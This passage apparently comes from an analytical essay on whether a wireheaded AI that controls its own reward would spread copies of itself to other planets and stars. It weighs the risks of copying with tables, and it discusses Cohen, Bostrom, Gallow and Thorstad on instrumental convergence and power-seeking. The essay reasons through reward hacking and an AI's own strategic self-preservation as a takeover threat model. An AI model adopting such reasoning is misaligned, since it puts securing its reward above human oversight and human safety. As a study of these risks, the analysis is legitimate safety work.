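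Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence without rivals might choose not to develop a technology that could threaten its internal stability, just as a world government might avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier. An AI with many copies would have to consider this risk too.

Even a perfect copy might not share the original's goal. If the AI wants its own reward channel to read 1, its copy wants the copy's channel to read 1. The copy could then become a rival, so the case for expansion depends on whether the AI counts a distant copy's reward as its own.

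Cohen expects two equally advanced reward-maximizers to cooperate. Most of their defences, such as a system for deflecting comets, would protect both, and each could get its maximal reward without reducing the other's. This seems plausible while neither could easily win a fight. But an agent that works to remove one-in-a-million risks has a reason to attack once it is less likely to lose the fight than to ever be attacked by the other.

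A simple calculation shows how this danger limits the useful number of copies. Suppose, as before, that each copy fails independently in 10% of years and the AI replaces lost copies annually. Suppose also that each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of turning hostile and destroying all the others. With N copies, the yearly risk is about

0.1^N + N × 10⁻⁹.

| Copies | Chance that all fail independently | Chance that one destroys the rest | Total yearly risk |
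|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 12 | 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

Nine is the safest number of copies, and 10,000 copies are about as dangerous as five. The one-in-a-billion chance of hostility is invented, but even if hostility were a thousand times rarer, the safest number would rise only to 12.

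### Distance, new technology and visibility

Distance makes it harder to notice that a copy has changed. Sites on Earth could compare their programs every second, but an exchange with a copy at the nearest star would take more than eight years. By the time the AI learned of a problem, the copy could have built weapons or sent out copies of its own.

Self-copying probes would multiply any mistake. If each probe builds two more, the fortieth generation has about 1.1 trillion probes. If one copy in a billion develops a serious fault as it is built, about 1,100 probes in that generation have new faults, and others inherit faults from earlier generations. A fault that made probes copy themselves faster would also spread faster than the original design.

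Checksums could make accidental copying errors much rarer than one in a billion. They offer less protection against deliberate changes, such as an upgrade to suit local conditions, because a copy that rewrites its program can calculate a new checksum to match. An AI could forbid such changes, but then its distant copies would be less able to deal with problems it had not foreseen.

Some of the technology for expanding would be dangerous even if every copy kept its goal. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probe would carry about twice the energy of a kilometre-wide asteroid, and the launcher would have to fire hundreds of millions of them. A faulty or hostile copy that controlled the launcher could aim it at the AI's own sites.

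The AI would also become easier to find. Solar collectors that captured a third of the Sun's light would give off more than 10²⁰ times as much waste heat as a one-megawatt site. Unless it was racing a rival civilization, the AI could avoid both dangers by spreading slowly with ordinary spacecraft.

### Weighing the gain against the risk

Cohen's example shows how small the gain from another layer of protection can be. Raising the chance of success from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ improves it by

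10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷ = 9 × 10⁻⁷,

or a little less than one in a million. Suppose the project that achieves this has a probability f of ending the reward straight away. The AI should start it only if

(1 − f) × (1 − 10⁻⁷) > 1 − 10⁻⁶,

which means that f has to be below about 9 × 10⁻⁷. A riskier project would make the reward less safe, however much energy it brought in.

The next step, from 1 − 10⁻⁷ to 1 − 10⁻⁸, gains 9 × 10⁻⁸, so the AI can accept only a tenth as much risk to achieve it. No project can remove more risk than the AI already faces, so any further project has to be safer as the AI becomes safer.

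Applying the same test to the designs for one site, three continents, two planets and two star systems gives the largest one-off risk that could be worth taking for each step. These figures assume the copies share no hidden flaw.

| Step | Largest acceptable risk over a million years | Largest acceptable risk over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| One site to three continents | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
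| Three continents to two planets | 0.4% | 98% |
| Two planets to two star systems | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 2,300 |
| Anything beyond two star systems | 1 in 27 trillion | 1 in 27 billion |

An AI that plans a billion years ahead has a strong reason to reach a second planet, because it would have only about a 2% chance of surviving that long on three continents. But it shouldn't rush, since spending 10,000 years on tests would add a risk of only about 0.004%. That is worth accepting if the tests reduce the project's risk by more than that amount. An AI with a short planning horizon would not have this reason to expand.

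Beyond the second planet, the AI would have trouble showing that a project was safe enough. To be 95% confident from trials alone that the risk of failure is below 9 × 10⁻⁷, it would need about 3.3 million trials without a failure. For a risk of one in 27 trillion, it would need about 80 trillion. It could run the trials far from its reward channel and replace many of them with calculation, but it would then have to trust the calculation to the same degree.

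Some risks from new copies last as long as the copies do, so the AI has to compare the yearly risk they add with the yearly risk they remove. In the earlier comparison, a second planet removes nearly all of a yearly risk of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 250 million. If the copies there have a greater yearly chance than that of destroying everything, the AI is safer without them.

None of this refutes Cohen and Hutter's claim that more energy can always lower the risk. The AI might spend the extra energy on thicker walls, or on computers that check its program for flaws, as Bostrom suggests when he writes of using surplus resources to calculate better plans. Such measures would create fewer new dangers than distant copies. But the machines that collect the energy can also break down or come under the control of a faulty program. Even if there is always a safe use for another joule, an AI that is already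 very safe might not be able to tell that use from a harmful one.

### When success is almost certain

Cohen makes a similar point himself. The interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that an advanced agent would change its own code, since this is easier than building a comet defence. Cohen replied that once the agent is at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of maximal reward forever, "things that have never been done before" become a little less of a good idea. For example, breaking apart the computer might impair the agent's ability to act effectively.

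The same reasoning applies to expansion. At that level of confidence, no project can make the agent's reward safer by more than one chance in ten billion, so an untried project would have to be almost flawless to help. Expansion is untried, since nobody has ever launched a self-copying probe or kept one program running at two stars.

Expansion is still easier to try safely than self-modification. A factory on the Moon can break down without affecting a reward channel on Earth, whereas an AI that rewrites its program eventually has to run on the new version. Staying on Earth is also untested over these periods, since no machine has run for a million years. The ageing Sun will eventually force the AI to move anyway.

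Cohen's remark therefore limits his energy argument but does not refute it. The agent would keep looking for safer arrangements, but it would stop building when the best remaining project added as much risk as it removed. On the earlier figures, an AI on three continents has not reached that point if it plans a million years or more ahead, while an AI at two stars probably has.

### Does having a goal mean seeking resources?

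Bostrom's paperclip example illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, including survival and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and would probably fail. Gallow also rejects the reply that a superintelligence would face lower costs. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

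Gallow then asks what a rational superintelligence would do if its desires were random. Each possible outcome gets a random score, with no outcome favored in advance. Between any two actions, the superintelligence is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several decisions in a row, three tendencies appear:

- **It tends to leave less to chance.** An action with many possible outcomes has an expected score that averages over all of them. The average is usually close to the middle, so such an action is less often the best one.
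- **It tends to keep its desires.** Suppose that changing them would make it choose A over B. It then compares A under the new desires with whichever of A and B it likes better under its present ones. If all three outcomes have independent random scores of the same kind, one of the two that keep its desires comes out best two-thirds of the time.
- **It tends to keep its options open.** If one action leads to a single outcome and another leaves a choice among many, the best outcome is more likely to be among the many.

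Gallow finds no general tendency to gather resources or even to survive. In one example, a superintelligence can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. With random desires, it would often play, because playing leaves more choices open.

Gallow's results barely apply to a wireheaded AI, because its desires are not random. It wants permanent reward, so it wouldn't play Russian roulette to have more choices, and it would gather resources whenever doing so made the reward safer. However, some useful resources may still not be worth pursuing. A second star system might be useful to have, but trying to reach it could be too dangerous. Gallow is also right that effort is a drawback only for an agent that wants to avoid it. In this case, that supports Cohen's argument, because a wireheaded AI cares only about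 risks to its reward.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that an agent can pursue resources without pursuing them to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the law matter too.

A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad criticizes, is a useful comparison for the wireheaded AI. In it, an agent divides its resources among regions of the universe. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region and can take out more resources than it puts in, it will do so whenever the extra resources help it achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but not especially novel, and objects that it reveals little about agents that do care about humanity.

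A wireheaded AI is unusually close to the agent in this model because it cares only about its reward. But every action in the model has a fixed result, so taking resources from one region never unexpectedly puts the others at risk. That risk is the wireheaded AI's main reason not to expand. Its reward is also already at the maximum, so extra resources can help only by making the reward last longer.

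Most of Thorstad's other objections concern whether anyone would build such an agent. Designers might give it moral understanding, several goals or simple technical limits. These are good reasons to doubt that a wireheaded AI will ever exist, but they don't affect what it would do if permanent reward were its only goal.

Thorstad also suggests that bounded utility or risk aversion could make an agent less willing to take resources from others. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion and short horizons as ways to avoid the behavior they predict. Bounding utility is not enough by itself, because an agent that has reached the bound can still try to become more certain of staying there.

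Risk aversion makes no difference if the only possible outcomes are keeping the reward and losing it, because the better option is always the one with the higher chance of keeping it. It can matter if the AI cares how long the reward lasts. Suppose staying home guarantees a billion years of reward, while expanding has an equal chance of giving three billion years or none. Expanding gives 1.5 billion years on average, so a risk-neutral AI would expand. An AI that valued the reward by the square root of its length in billions of years would score staying home at 1 and expanding at about 0.87, so it would stay.
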